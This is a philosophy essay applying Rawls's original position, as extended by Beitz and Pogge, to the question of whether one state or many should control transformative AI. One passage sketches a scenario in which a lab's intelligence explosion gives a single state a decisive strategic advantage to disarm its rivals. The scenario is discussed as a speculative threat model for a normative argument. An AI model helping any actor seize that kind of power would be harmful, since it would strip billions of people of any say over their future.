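# Who should control transformative AI if no one knew their nationality: the global original position applied

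## The question and the ideas it rests on

The global original position is a thought experiment in political philosophy in which people choose rules for the whole world without knowing which country they belong to. One question they could face is who should control artificial intelligence powerful enough to transform the world economy and the balance of power between states. They would have to answer it knowing that they could turn out to be American, Chinese, Nigerian or Bolivian.

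In real life, these four people would have very different reasons for their answers. According to *The AI Balance of Power*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, the United States had about 75 percent of the world's GPU cluster performance (a measure of how well the chips that train and run AI models work together) in May 2025, and China had 15 percent. An American therefore has some reason to hope that a single country ends up in charge, since that country might well be the United States, while a Bolivian has no such reason. Hiding everyone's nationality is a way to find out what they would choose if they could not favour their own country.

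The device comes from the American philosopher John Rawls, who set it out in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He designed it for a more domestic purpose.

### Rawls's original position

Rawls wanted principles for the "basic structure" of a society, his term for the main institutions that shape people's life prospects: the constitution, the economic system with its property laws, and the legal forms of the family. He imagined people choosing these principles in an "original position".

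Each party in the original position acts as a trustee for one person and tries to get that person the best deal available. The parties don't set out to help one another. They also don't envy one another, so a party cares how much their own person ends up with, but not whether someone else ends up with more.

The parties choose behind a "veil of ignorance". In *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls says they do not know their place in society, their class or status, their luck in the distribution of intelligence and strength, or even their own idea of a good life. *Original Position*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adds race, gender, and the history and wealth of the society they will live in. They keep their general knowledge, including how markets work, what psychologists and political scientists have found out about people, and the accepted results of the other sciences.

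This leaves an obvious difficulty. How can a trustee get a good deal for someone without knowing what that person wants? Rawls's answer is a list of "primary goods", things that are useful for almost any plan of life:

- rights and liberties;
- powers and opportunities;
- income and wealth;
- the social bases of self-respect, meaning the features of institutions that let people feel confident that others respect them and their place in society.

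The parties want more of these rather than less. Rawls uses "powers" narrowly to mean the prerogatives that come with offices and positions of authority, and he lists them separately from money.

The parties then receive a list of conceptions of justice from the history of philosophy, including several versions of utilitarianism, and compare them in pairs until one remains that they all accept. Nobody has anything to bargain with, since they all have the same information and the same interests. A single person can therefore run the whole exercise alone by reasoning under the same restrictions, which is why it makes sense to put the question about AI to one person with four possible passports.

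Rawls argued that the parties would agree on two principles. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties, such as freedom of conscience and the vote. The second allows inequalities in income and position only if the better positions are open to all on fair terms and the inequalities are to the greatest benefit of the worst-off. Rawls called this last condition the difference principle. The first principle takes priority over the second, so in normal conditions the parties may not trade away basic liberties for money.

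The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why the outcome should be fair by comparing Rawls's approach with John Locke's social contract, which is made by people who know exactly who they are. Suppose such people negotiate a constitution. Men with property can hold out for good terms, while women and poorer men might rationally accept a state in which they have no vote, because that is still better than having no state. Everyone consents, but the result is unjust. Rawls blamed the starting point, where people could use a strong position as a threat. If no one knows their position, no one can make that threat, and the fairness of the situation carries over to whatever the parties agree on.

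Rawls did not apply this to AI, but the parallel is close. A government that knows it has three quarters of the relevant computing power can insist on its own terms, and governments with none will accept them simply because their alternative is worse. Their agreement would be very weak evidence that the terms were fair.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made an early version of what is now a standard objection, that a hypothetical agreement binds nobody. Rawls never claimed that it did. He offered the original position as a way of working out what people are already committed to. If you accept that being born rich is no reason to get more say over the constitution, you have to accept the principles that follow when nobody can appeal to being born rich. The argument is therefore only as strong as the convictions it starts from. For AI, it depends on the conviction that being born in a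 country with a lead in technology is no reason to get more say over everyone's future, which plenty of people would dispute.

### Transformative AI and the forms of control

The term "transformative AI" came into use through the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines it as future AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Open Philanthropy later reported that most people who saw this definition misunderstood it, perhaps because it sounds similar to the phrase "fourth industrial revolution". The comparison is meant literally, as a change on the scale of the move from farms to factories.

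*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that it is far from obvious what change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would amount to, even given Karnofsky's examples, such as AI that outperforms humans in a wide array of jobs. Changes in power matter most for the question of control, so the working definition of transformative AI here is AI that changes the economy and the distribution of power at least as much as the industrial revolution did.

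People who worry that control of transformative AI could end up in one place usually point to a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the rest of the world. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how this could happen. One project builds AGI (artificial general intelligence) first, and by default its board decides what that AI obeys. If AI then speeds up AI research enough (an "intelligence explosion"), the project reaches superintelligence while everyone else is still well behind. It could then automate nearly the whole economy, raise an army quickly, disarm other powers and stop anyone from catching up.

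That is a long chain, and Forethought calls it speculative. It depends on how fast AI progress becomes, how long the fast phase lasts, and whether the leader can manage without outside suppliers. Other countries might also threaten war, or withhold parts needed for making chips, to get access themselves. But the thought experiment works even if the chain is unlikely, as long as the parties can't rule it out.

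The parties choose between arrangements for controlling AI. Under *unipolar control*, one state, or a body it directs, has the final say over the most capable AI and can prevent rivals from emerging. Under *shared control*, several states, or a body answerable to them, must agree on the main decisions. A decisive strategic advantage is a capability, and it doesn't always lead to unipolar control. A state with such an advantage could hand power back to the others, or a coalition could hold the advantage jointly.

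Unipolar control is sometimes confused with a "singleton". In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) use this term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can fend off any threat to its supremacy. Unipolar control on a world scale would be a singleton, but so would a world body in which Bolivia had a vote, if it were strong enough. An argument that the world needs a singleton is therefore not necessarily an argument that one country should run it.

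Rawls also required that principles contain no proper names and no descriptions rigged to pick out a particular party. Applied to AI, this rules out both "the United States should control it" and "the country with the most chips in May 2025 should control it". The parties can still choose to give one state the final say, but they must do so without knowing which state that will be, or whether they will be insiders (members of the state in control) or outsiders (everyone else).

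### Control is one thing, a share of the gains another

Who decides about transformative AI and who gets rich from it are separate questions, though they are easily confused. A person can have a say in the decisions without getting rich, and vice versa.

Forethought tentatively favours an arrangement in which a coalition of democratic countries governs the first AGI project, with fixed and weighted votes. Countries outside the coalition receive major benefits and credible assurances that nobody will violate their sovereignty. If Bolivia is outside the coalition, a Bolivian may become far richer than today but will have no vote on what the project does.

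If Nigeria's government won a seat on the controlling body, the country would have a say, but the seat would not by itself help a Nigerian who had lost her wages and owned no shares. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how automation would by default move income from workers to the owners of capital, with wages collapsing in the extreme case.

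The American could even end up with neither. 80,000 Hours mainly fears that control over AI will shrink to a tiny number of people inside the leading country, and that the vast majority will lose any meaningful say in decisions that shape their lives. Calling a citizen in that position an "insider" would overstate their influence.

The economic gains may be easier to share than control. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that giving every person $40,000 a year from 5 percent of world GDP would require a world economy 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, or about six doublings. They also imagine a state so rich that 0.1 percent of its GDP would buy everyone on Earth an excellent life. It would then matter far more whether the state gave 0.1 percent or nothing than whether it gave 1 percent or 10. If growth on anything like this scale arrives, outsiders could do very well financially under unipolar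 control, but they would depend on the continued goodwill of a state they cannot vote out.

Rawls lists powers and income as separate primary goods, which helps to distinguish having a say over AI from the money it might bring. He also tied self-respect to equal citizenship, which gives the parties a reason to want a say apart from that money. Both points have to be extended to apply here, because Rawls was thinking of offices within a state and of fellow citizens. Treating Bolivia's lack of a vote on AI as the same kind of loss is a reconstruction of his view.

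### Two rules of choice

Even if the parties know their options and what they want, they still need a rule for choosing under uncertainty. The two most discussed rules are *maximin* and *expected utility*. A person using maximin picks the option whose worst possible outcome is best. A person using expected utility multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option, and picks the option with the highest total.

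Whether the parties would accept unipolar control depends largely on whether they use maximin or expected utility. The worst position under unipolar control is presumably that of an outsider facing a state that uses its power badly. A party who follows maximin judges unipolar control by that position alone, while one who follows expected utility also considers how likely it is and weighs it against the possible benefits, such as ending a race in which rival developers skimp on safety. Maximin doesn't automatically lead to shared control, which could also end in disaster if states that must all agree fail to do so in time. Rawls defended maximin for the choice of a society's basic structure, while the economist John Harsanyi held that rational parties would maximise expected utility.

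### Who has brought the veil to AI

In a short passage headed "Veil of ignorance", Bostrom and colleagues start from uncertainty that people actually have. Nobody today is sure when or where advanced AI will arrive, or who will build it. Most people would rather have a secure, moderate share of wealth than gamble on a fortune, so it would be to almost everyone's advantage to agree now on something like insurance, which would redistribute some of the gains later.

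They make a similar argument about power. They suggest that most people would prefer certain power over their own life to a 10 percent chance of power over ten people's lives and a 90 percent chance of none. The expected number of lives is the same either way (0.1 × 10 = 1), so the preference looks like diminishing returns to power. But someone could refuse the gamble simply because power over their own life is a different good from power over a stranger's. The example best supports a guarantee that individuals keep control of their own affairs, which leaves open which states should control the AI. The same paper also allows that it might be good for *some* actor to have a decisive strategic advantage, as a last resort, if the world were otherwise heading for a catastrophic failure of coordination.

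The philosopher Iason Gabriel, of the AI company DeepMind, stays closer to Rawls. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), he considers what principles people would choose to regulate AI if they did not know who they were or what they believed. He thinks they would want it to be safe and, somewhat more tentatively, that they would want opportunities for human control. He adds that they might object to large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose. A strong version of this objection would require AI to work to the greatest benefit of the least well off, which Gabriel says would mean the world's worst-off people in a global context. This is very close to a global original position. But his principles cover how AI should behave and whom it should benefit, and he doesn't discuss which state, or how many states, should control it.

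Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) addresses the question of control more directly. It makes a case for the United States and China agreeing to share future resources while neither can tell which of them would otherwise dominate. This uncertainty is again real, and only two parties face it. The Nigerian and the Bolivian have no part in the negotiations, and the logic of the deal does not require including them.

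No published work seems to make the full global argument, from parties who do not know their nationality to a verdict on who should control transformative AI. Making it requires combining two literatures. Writers on AI governance describe the arrangements of control and how they could go wrong. The parties have to come from the literature on global justice, because Rawls's own parties choose for a single self-contained society. Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge argued that the parties should represent all human beings.

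## How Beitz and Pogge extended the original position to the world

Rawls himself sketched an international original position in *A Theory of Justice*, but its parties represent countries, not the people who live in them. Delegates from different nations meet to settle the rules between them without knowing the particular circumstances of their own society. Rawls expected "no surprises". He thought the delegates would agree on self-determination, non-intervention, the keeping of treaties, a right of self-defence and limits on how countries fight wars, which is roughly what international law already contained.

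### Rawls's society of peoples

Rawls worked the idea out in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). A "people" is a society with its own government. It is "well-ordered" if it is liberal or "decent", Rawls's term for a society that need not be a democracy but respects human rights, consults its members and doesn't attack its neighbours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013) lists the eight principles that Rawls thought such peoples would accept. Peoples are free and independent, keep their treaties, count as equals in the agreements that bind them, stay out of one another's affairs, go to war only in self-defence, observe limits in fighting, and honour human rights. They also have a duty to assist peoples whose conditions prevent them from having a just or decent government.

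Rawls deliberately left the difference principle off this list. His delegates don't know how large, rich or powerful their people is, but they know it has enough resources to be well-ordered, and Rawls assumed that a people wants nothing beyond that. The duty of assistance therefore ends once every society is well-ordered, and no country owes another further transfers after that, however large the gap between rich and poor countries. Even before that point, Rawls expected assistance to consist more of advice and institution-building than of money.

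Rawls's delegates would have little to say about AI making Americans fifty times richer than Bolivians, provided that Bolivia remained well-ordered, but they would have more to say about who controlled the AI. Rawls allowed that inequality between peoples is unjust when it has unjust effects on their relations, for instance when one people can no longer negotiate treaties as an equal. A decisive strategic advantage would be an especially clear case, because it would leave the other peoples with little independence and little equality in making agreements. So although Rawls never considered the question, his principles seem to give Bolivia's delegate grounds for objecting to unipolar control.

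Rawls might have replied that a well-ordered people wouldn't abuse its advantage, since he thought such peoples would be satisfied with their position in the world. But he was assuming an ideal world, and there is no guarantee that the states that might lead in AI would be satisfied in the same way.

### The argument from natural resources

Beitz (1975) made the best-known early attempt to give the Bolivian herself a place in the original position, in *Justice and international relations*, an article he expanded into a book four years later. The timing mattered because, as Beitz (2019) recalls in *Fifty Years of Global Justice*, developing countries had pressed for a new international economic order, and the UN General Assembly had issued a declaration demanding one in 1974. Beitz argued that anyone who accepts Rawls's theory for their own country has reason to accept something like it for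 the world, but he didn't set out to show that Rawls was right about justice.

He began by granting Rawls's picture of self-sufficient countries that hardly trade, and argued that Rawls had overlooked something even there.

1. Natural resources are scarce and unevenly spread, and a society needs adequate access to them to function.
2. Nobody deserves to be born on top of a gold mine, and nobody has a special claim to the gold before taking it.
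3. When a resource is scarce, those who take it leave others worse off, so they owe the others a justification.
4. The parties don't know what lies under their own country.

The parties would therefore agree to a resource redistribution principle, which gives each society a fair chance to develop just institutions and an economy that meets its members' basic needs. Beitz started from the idea that each person has an equal claim to a share of the total resources. Unequal shares are acceptable if they bring the greatest benefit to those who get less.

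Rawls had made a similar point about natural talents, which people also do nothing to deserve, and many readers objected that talents are part of who someone is. Beitz replied that resources avoid this problem. A person may take pride in being able to play the *Appassionata*, but it would be odd to take that kind of pride in diamonds under the back yard.

A lead in AI is only partly like the diamonds, because the companies, universities and capital markets behind the American lead took a great deal of work to build. But AI also depends on natural resources. Sahebi and Formosa (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Global Justice*, describe a supply chain that needs critical minerals, energy, data and labour, and they point out that much of the extraction takes place in low- and middle-income countries whose citizens may miss out on the benefits. A resource redistribution principle would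 give those citizens a claim on the minerals, but not on the engineering that turns the minerals into chips or the research that uses the chips to build a model, which presumably add most of the value.

But the resource argument may apply better to control of transformative AI than to the technology itself. Beitz borrowed John Locke's idea that taking something is harmless if it leaves "enough and as good" for everyone else. Training a model can pass this test, because one country's model doesn't prevent another country from training its own. A decisive strategic advantage fails the test because only one state or coalition can have it at a time, and the holder could use it to stop anyone else from ever gaining one.

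This goes well beyond anything Beitz wrote, and an obvious objection is that getting there first takes effort. Beitz allowed that a fair principle might reward societies for the effort they put into extracting resources, but such a reward is a share of the product. It is much harder to see how effort could earn a country the right to stop everyone else from making the same effort.

### The argument from interdependence

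Beitz's other argument drops the assumption that countries are self-sufficient, and has a much more radical conclusion.

1. Rawls's principles apply to schemes of social cooperation, because cooperation produces benefits and burdens that would not otherwise exist, and people need a fair way of dividing them.
2. Rawls applied the principles within single countries because he assumed that each country was a self-contained scheme.
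3. Countries are not self-contained. Trade and foreign investment produce large benefits and costs, and there are international rules on money, tariffs and property that affect who gets them.
4. National borders therefore don't mark the limits of cooperation, and there is no reason to let the parties know which side of a border they live on.
5. Nothing in Rawls's reasoning for his two principles depends on the size of the society.

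The parties would then choose the difference principle for the world as a whole. Beitz meant it to apply to persons, and the worst-off group in the world need not be the population of any one country. Besides payments from rich countries to poor ones, the principle could therefore require changes within rich countries, if these would improve the position of the worst-off people anywhere.

The British philosopher Brian Barry thought premise 3 made too much of trade. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he notes that people have traded pottery and weapons since prehistoric times, yet we hardly think of the Beaker Folk (a prehistoric European people) as one cooperative enterprise with their trading partners.

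Beitz accepted something close to this. He imagined two self-sufficient countries that begin to trade apples for pears, and agreed that the richer one would not suddenly have to share all its wealth. He put the threshold at the point where institutions that people cannot realistically avoid deeply affect their lives. A poor country with a single export crop is formally free to leave the world market, but leaving would ruin it, so it accepts terms that others set. Beitz admitted that he had not entirely settled where the threshold lies.

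AI already has some of the features Beitz was looking for. Drawing on the legal scholar Anu Bradford, Sahebi and Formosa describe three dominant ways of regulating the digital economy: a market-led American one, a state-led Chinese one and a rights-based European one. In practice, most other countries will have to live with these three powers' rules, which they had little or no part in writing, so the relationship goes far beyond trading apples for pears.

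But transformative AI could also reduce interdependence. Today a country that leads in AI needs foreign minerals, factories and customers. If it automated nearly its whole economy, it might need very little from the rest of the world. Beitz's premise 3 would then become less true, and outsiders' claims would weaken just as they lost any bargaining power they had. A theory of justice is flawed if it protects people less when they are less useful to the powerful.

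In his 1983 article *Cosmopolitan Ideals and National Sentiment*, Beitz stopped relying on existing cooperation. He argued instead that people belong in the original position because they have two powers that Rawls had ascribed to every moral person: the capacity for a sense of justice, and the capacity to form, revise and pursue an idea of a good life. People have these powers whether or not they trade with anyone. Cooperation still matters because principles for global institutions are useful only if such institutions are possible, but the institutions don't have to exist already.

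Under the revised argument, it is no longer clear why distributive justice should exclude people who have never shared any institutions with us. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the main camps in the later debate agree that if the lost city of Atlantis turned up tomorrow, we would not owe its inhabitants distributive justice, for exactly that reason. Readers who find it absurd to include the Atlanteans will prefer the 1979 version. But the outsiders in an automated world differ from the Atlanteans, who by assumption have had nothing to do with us. A state with unipolar control over AI could affect every outsider, even if it never bought anything from them.

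In *Cosmopolitanism and Global Justice*, Beitz (2005) also corrected his earlier suggestion that economic interdependence after 1945 had made global justice an issue for the first time. Economic globalisation goes back at least to the middle of the nineteenth century, and in some respects it went further then. If interdependence is what matters, Rawls's assumption of self-contained countries was already out of date in the nineteenth century.

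### Pogge and the choice between persons and peoples

Thomas Pogge, a student of Rawls, argued more directly in his book *Realizing Rawls* (1989). Rawls wanted institutions that people could justify without appealing to the luck of their birth. Pogge observed that nationality is "just one further deep contingency", like genetic endowment, race, gender and social class. People are born with it and can rarely escape it, and it greatly affects what they can expect from life. Pogge saw no reason why the parties should know their nationality if they must not know their class.

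Pogge then argued that a world of sovereign states with rules on property and trade is a human arrangement that governments could change. He concluded that we can justify the present order only if the inequalities it produces tend to make the worst social position as good as it would be under any feasible alternative. In 1979 Beitz had focused on who helps produce the benefits, while Pogge was more interested in who has to live under the rules. This difference becomes important if a country can produce the benefits of AI by itself.

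In *An Egalitarian Law of Peoples* (1994), Pogge asked what Rawls's delegates would want if they cared about the people they represent. He proposed taxing the use of natural resources and giving the revenue to the world's poor. A similar tax could apply to the gains from AI, but like Beitz's resource principle, it would not change who controls the technology.

Pogge's complaint about how Rawls's peoples make their agreements bears more closely on control. In *Cosmopolitanism*, he notes that Rawls leaves global institutions to negotiation between peoples, with no standard of social justice to constrain the result. Governments bring unequal expertise and bargaining power to these negotiations, which overlook the interests of individuals, especially those in poor or non-liberal countries. On Pogge's account, Rawls therefore allows between peoples the kind of bargaining that the veil of ignorance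 rules out within a society.

Whether the parties represent persons or peoples affects how they would judge control of AI. Suppose the leading state is "decent" but undemocratic, and a few officials decide what its AI does. A delegate for that people would see a great success, because their people is in charge. A trustee for one of its citizens would see that the citizen has no more say than a Bolivian and, unlike the Bolivian, lives within easy reach of the officials. If the parties represent persons, the worst position under unipolar control might therefore be inside the leading country, a possibility that parties representing peoples would miss.

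Nili, in *A Poggean passport for fairness*, offers a careful defence of Rawls on this point. He reads *A Theory of Justice* as being mainly about equal standing, and less about shares of income. Rawls called self-respect perhaps the most important primary good, and he thought that in a just society it rests on the public affirmation of everyone's equal rights. Nili argues that only sovereign institutions can provide this affirmation, so it makes sense for Rawls's principles to apply among the citizens of one state and for peoples to be the parties between states. (Nili is not defending the whole package. He thinks *The Law of Peoples* fails because the actual world is so unlike the one it describes.)

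This is a plausible reading of Rawls, and it explains why he could be so relaxed about a rich Norway next to a poorer country. It works less well once one state has the final say over transformative AI. If people's self-respect depends on having equal standing in the institutions with supreme power over them, and another country's government now holds that power over Nigerians, then public affirmation by the Nigerian government is no longer enough. On Nili's own reading, unipolar control would seem to be a serious loss for outsiders, even if they became rich.

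Placing persons behind the veil does not by itself determine which institutions the parties would choose. Beitz says explicitly that nothing follows automatically about whether there should be a sovereign global authority. Pogge makes the same point in reply to Rawls, who followed Kant in warning that a world government would end in either despotism or civil strife. If they are right, Pogge says, parties who care equally about all human beings will reject a world government for that reason and choose a federation, a league or a system of states instead. Pogge himself prefers to disperse sovereignty over several levels.

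Pogge also thinks that Rawls misread Kant. The passage Rawls relied on warns against a single power that has overruled the rest and created a "universal monarchy", and Pogge finds no warning in Kant against a peaceful merger of republics. If Pogge is right, Kant's warning applies more naturally to control by one state than to a world body in which everyone has a vote.

### The girl in Azerbaijan

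Some people have almost no connection with the AI economy. They don't mine its minerals or label its data, and they may never use its products. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence. If creating superintelligence carries some risk of human extinction, she bears that risk like everyone else, though nobody asked her and she can't opt out.

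They conclude that fairness requires her to receive a commensurate share of the benefits if things go well. They generalise this into a "Risk Compensation Princip​le", under which policymakers should consider compensating people for the risks that others impose on them, especially where no one could compensate them for the harm itself. Extinction is the extreme case, since no one would be left to pay or be paid. They add that a badly designed scheme could discourage useful risk-taking. The girl may also gain from other people's AI, for instance through new medicines, and a scheme that charged developers for the risks without crediting them for such gains could worsen their incentives.

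Their conclusion is about benefits, but the example also supports giving the girl some say over the risk, at least through someone who has to answer to her. Suppose the developers could halve the risk by waiting two years. A guaranteed payment wouldn't give her a way to ask them to wait. People who may lose their lives usually want some influence over the size of the risk as well as a payment for bearing it, and a party who might turn out to be this girl would probably want the same. This argument is not enough to establish shared control, because a single careful state might keep the risk lower than a committee that can't agree.

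A shared risk does not by itself make people part of a common basic structure, which is a lasting set of institutions. The Chernobyl accident spread fallout over much of Europe in 1986 and gave Swedes a legitimate grievance, but it was a single event and did not make Swedes and Soviet citizens members of one society.

However, the parties are choosing between lasting institutions. Whether control is unipolar or shared, it would govern one of the largest influences on the girl's life, and she could not avoid it. So even if AI creates no common structure today, the parties would be choosing one. This seems a better reason to include her than any based on trade, and it would hold even if automation made trade unnecessary.

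### Does justice need a common state?

Several philosophers have accepted that the world economy is highly connected but denied that this is enough to create duties of justice across borders. In *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005), Thomas Nagel argued that we owe socioeconomic justice only to fellow members of our state, because a state coerces its citizens and does so *in their name*. Citizens are subject to the law and are also, in a sense, its authors, so they can demand a justification for the inequalities it produces. Nagel recognised humanitarian duties to people outside the state, such as preventing starvation and murder, but no duties of justice.

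Michael Blake's 2001 version is milder and starts from the value of personal autonomy. A legal system constantly coerces the people under it by defining what they own, enforcing contracts and taxing them, so it owes them a justification. Concern for their relative shares is part of that justification. People abroad are not subject to the same legal system, so they have a claim to a decent life but not to a similar share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this kind of view with Canada. Its economy is closely tied to the American one, but Canadians live under Canadian law, and nobody thinks they should vote in American elections.

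One reply is that states coerce foreigners too. Arash Abizadeh (2007) pointed to borders, which states enforce against the people they exclude. Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel (2006) used the World Trade Organization as their example. A government is formally free to stay out, but it would lose access to global markets, so in their words "opting out is not a real option". They concluded that global bodies have a direct rule-making relationship with the citizens of different countries.

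Blake's side can answer that making a citizen buy health insurance, stopping a migrant at the border and toppling a foreign government are all coercive but don't obviously call for the same response. Laura Valentini (2011) likewise argued that the forms of coercion found at the global level give rise to their own principles. This seems right, so Abizadeh's and Cohen and Sabel's examples are not enough to establish a global difference principle.

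The critics' case is easier to make for control of transformative AI than for the World Trade Organization. Under unipolar control, holding down rivals might mean cutting off another country's supply of chips, inspecting its data centres or destroying them. These acts are clearly coercive, so by Blake's own reasoning, the state that carries them out owes the people it coerces a justification they could accept as autonomous agents.

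Nagel could still say that the controlling state would not be acting in the outsiders' name. But then a state that claimed to govern AI on behalf of all humanity would owe outsiders justice, while one that openly governed it for its own benefit would owe them only humanitarian concern. It would be strange for the more selfish state to have the lighter obligations. Nagel's condition may explain what is special about fellow citizens, but it is a poor test of who is entitled to object to being dominated.

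Miriam Ronzoni (2009) suggested that philosophers should ask less whether a global basic structure exists and more whether one ought to exist, given how states use their power over each other. The second question seems more useful for AI, because if outsiders could raise claims of justice only after somebody had established control, they would be too late to influence who that was.

### Effort, responsibility and political culture

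Another objection is that a country's wealth depends partly on its own choices. Rawls described two peoples that begin with the same wealth and population. One saves and industrialises, while the other prefers a more leisurely way of life, and some decades later the first is twice as rich. Rawls thought it would be unacceptable to tax the first people to compensate the second, because each had made its own decision. The British philosopher David Miller developed this idea in *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007). He argued that nations are often collectively responsible for how well they do, and that a global principle of equality would keep cancelling the results of their choices.

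This translates easily to AI. If one country spends heavily on research, builds power stations and welcomes foreign engineers, and another does none of this, why should the second country get an equal say over the resulting AI?

The best-known reply is that only some of a country's people made these decisions. Kok-Chor Tan (1998) criticised Rawls for extending toleration to undemocratic peoples, and under that toleration individuals may end up poor because of policies they had no part in choosing. Even in a democracy, children inherit the results of decisions made before they were born. Most countries also never had the option of leading in AI in the way that Rawls's two peoples had the option of saving, so it is hard to say that Bolivia, for example, decided against building a frontier AI industry.

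Miller's point still has force against an equal division of the gains, and the parties might let the leading country keep much of what it earned. They might also let it give some priority to its own citizens, though how much is a separate question. Miller's point is much weaker when applied to control. When Rawls's industrious people becomes twice as rich, the leisurely people can carry on as before. Responsibility for its own choices is a reason for a country to enjoy or suffer their results, but it can't explain why those choices should put it in charge of another country.

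Rawls also made the empirical claim that the main cause of a people's wealth is its political culture and the institutions that go with it. He believed that a well-governed society could do well with few natural resources, and that money alone would not rescue a badly governed one. If he was right, Beitz gave resources too much importance, and the global order matters less than Beitz and Pogge supposed.

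Pogge replied that the global order helps determine which political cultures survive. Other governments will generally treat whoever holds power in a country as entitled to sell its oil and borrow in its name, however they came to power. This creates a financial incentive for a coup in any country with a lot of oil, and it helps dictators pay the soldiers who keep them in office. Bad institutions are then partly a product of rules that richer countries uphold. How much these rules contribute is an open empirical question, and Pogge's critics think he exaggerates their effect.

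Political culture may well explain much of a country's lead in AI, since good universities, reliable courts and a tolerance for failed start-ups presumably all help. But it can't protect a country that doesn't lead. Norway has an excellent political culture, yet if another state had unipolar control of AI, Norwegians would be outsiders just like Bolivians.

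## What the parties know and what is hidden from them

The veil can hide three things from parties choosing who will control transformative AI: which country they belong to, which country will lead in AI, and how the leader will treat outsiders. Hiding nationality is enough to stop them favouring their own country, even if they know everything else about the world. Hiding the leader's identity or behaviour therefore needs another justification, and Rawls and his critics disagree about whether there is one.

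### Nationality, the leader and its behaviour

The parties might know that the United States will lead but not know their own nationality. If each party is equally likely to be anyone alive today (a disputed assumption), the chance of being an insider under unipolar control is the American share of the world's population. The population statistics site Worldometer puts this share at 4.2 percent in 2026. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives a slightly lower American population, about 342.6 million, which is still about 4 percent of the world's. If China were certain to lead, the chance would be 17 percent. India has the largest share, just under 18 percent, so a party would have at least an 82 percent chance of being an outsider whichever country was in control.

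With an American lead, there are about 23 outsiders for every insider, so a party who compares average outcomes would judge unipolar control worse than shared control unless each insider gains at least 23 times as much as each outsider loses. With a Chinese lead, each insider would need to gain only about 5 times as much.

The calculation implies that a populous country should be in charge, other things being equal, which is a reason to be suspicious of the calculation. It treats every citizen of the leading country as a winner. In a hypothetical scenario from 80,000 Hours, a nine-member council of officials and AI executives directs hundreds of millions of AI workers and decides how the country invests and redistributes income. If only those nine people count as winners, a party's chance of being one is about one in 900 million, and the size of the country hardly matters.

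Suppose the parties think there is an 80 percent chance that the United States will lead and a 20 percent chance that China will. Their chance of being an insider is then 0.8 × 4.2 + 0.2 × 17.0, or about 6.8 percent. At even odds it is 10.6 percent. So not knowing the leader makes little difference to a party who doesn't know their nationality either. It would matter far more to an actual American, whose chance of being an insider is the chance that America leads. For the parties, the uncertainty mainly affects what they expect to happen to outsiders. They can't rely on how the United States in particular has treated weaker countries, so they have to consider how states with that much power tend to behave.

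The parties' choice depends most on how the leader would treat outsiders. If they knew the leader would share the gains generously and let other countries run their own affairs, a 96 percent chance of being an outsider would be much less frightening. Outsiders would still have no say in the main decisions, but the parties might accept that if they expected shared control to end in deadlock. If they knew the leader would exploit outsiders, they would reject unipolar control under either maximin or expected utility, unless the insiders' gains were enormous. The two rules are therefore most likely to disagree when the parties don't know how the leader will behave.

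### Thick and thin veils

Philosophers call a veil thick or thin depending on how much it hides. Rawls's veil is thick. It hides every particular fact about the parties and their society, and it gives them no basis for estimating their chances of ending up in any given position. Utilitarians such as Harsanyi prefer a thin veil, which hides only which person each of them is. The parties still know everyone's circumstances and desires.

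Parties behind a thin veil could use population shares, current tests of AI models and the historical record of the states that might lead in AI. Parties behind a thick veil couldn't arrive at the 4 percent figure, because they would know only that some state might gain a decisive strategic advantage and that states with great power over others sometimes abuse it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several reasons Rawls had for the thick veil. He worried that people would exploit a strong position, which is a reason to hide their nationality but little else. He also wanted principles that would hold for any society at any time, so he thought the history of a particular society was irrelevant. This reason applies to AI to some extent, because a rule that suits the leader of 2026 might be terrible for the leader of 2030. And he wanted the parties to represent people purely as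 free and equal moral persons, so that nothing else about them could affect the result.

His most interesting reason is that the institutions the parties are supposed to judge partly shape people's desires. In a segregated society, many people have racist preferences, and an observer who weighs everyone's preferences equally will count those too. Similarly, a survey might find that Bolivians don't much mind having no say over transformative AI. But people who have never had a say in such things may have learned not to expect one, and it would be unfair to use their low expectations as a reason to keep excluding them.

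Critics reply that the parties know too little to make a sensible choice. Utilitarians think justice means promoting people's good, which is hard to do without knowing what people want. Amartya Sen argues that the parties behind Rawls's veil would still face several reasonable principles and have no way to decide between them. Alasdair MacIntyre and Michael Sandel doubt that anyone can choose principles without knowing their deepest commitments. Rawls answers that the list of primary goods gives the parties enough information to choose.

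A simpler objection to a thick veil, in the case of AI, is that it excludes useful evidence. Someone choosing a surgeon for a stranger would want to see the surgeon's record, and reading it would not make them less impartial. Likewise, parties who don't know their nationality can study how China and the United States have behaved without becoming biased towards either.

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls lifts the veil of ignorance in stages. Once the parties have agreed on principles, he imagines a constitutional convention whose delegates learn general facts about their society, such as its resources, economic development and political culture, but still don't know who they are. Control of transformative AI looks more like a matter for this convention than a first principle of justice. A follower of Rawls could therefore let the parties know that the United States leads in AI, provided that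 they keep to the principles they have already chosen. Rawls designed the sequence for a single society, though, so applying it to the world is a further step. He also came to think that the lack of probabilities played only a minor part in his case for maximin, so parties behind a thin veil, who could estimate probabilities, would not automatically have to switch to expected utility.

### What the parties could know about AI in late 2026

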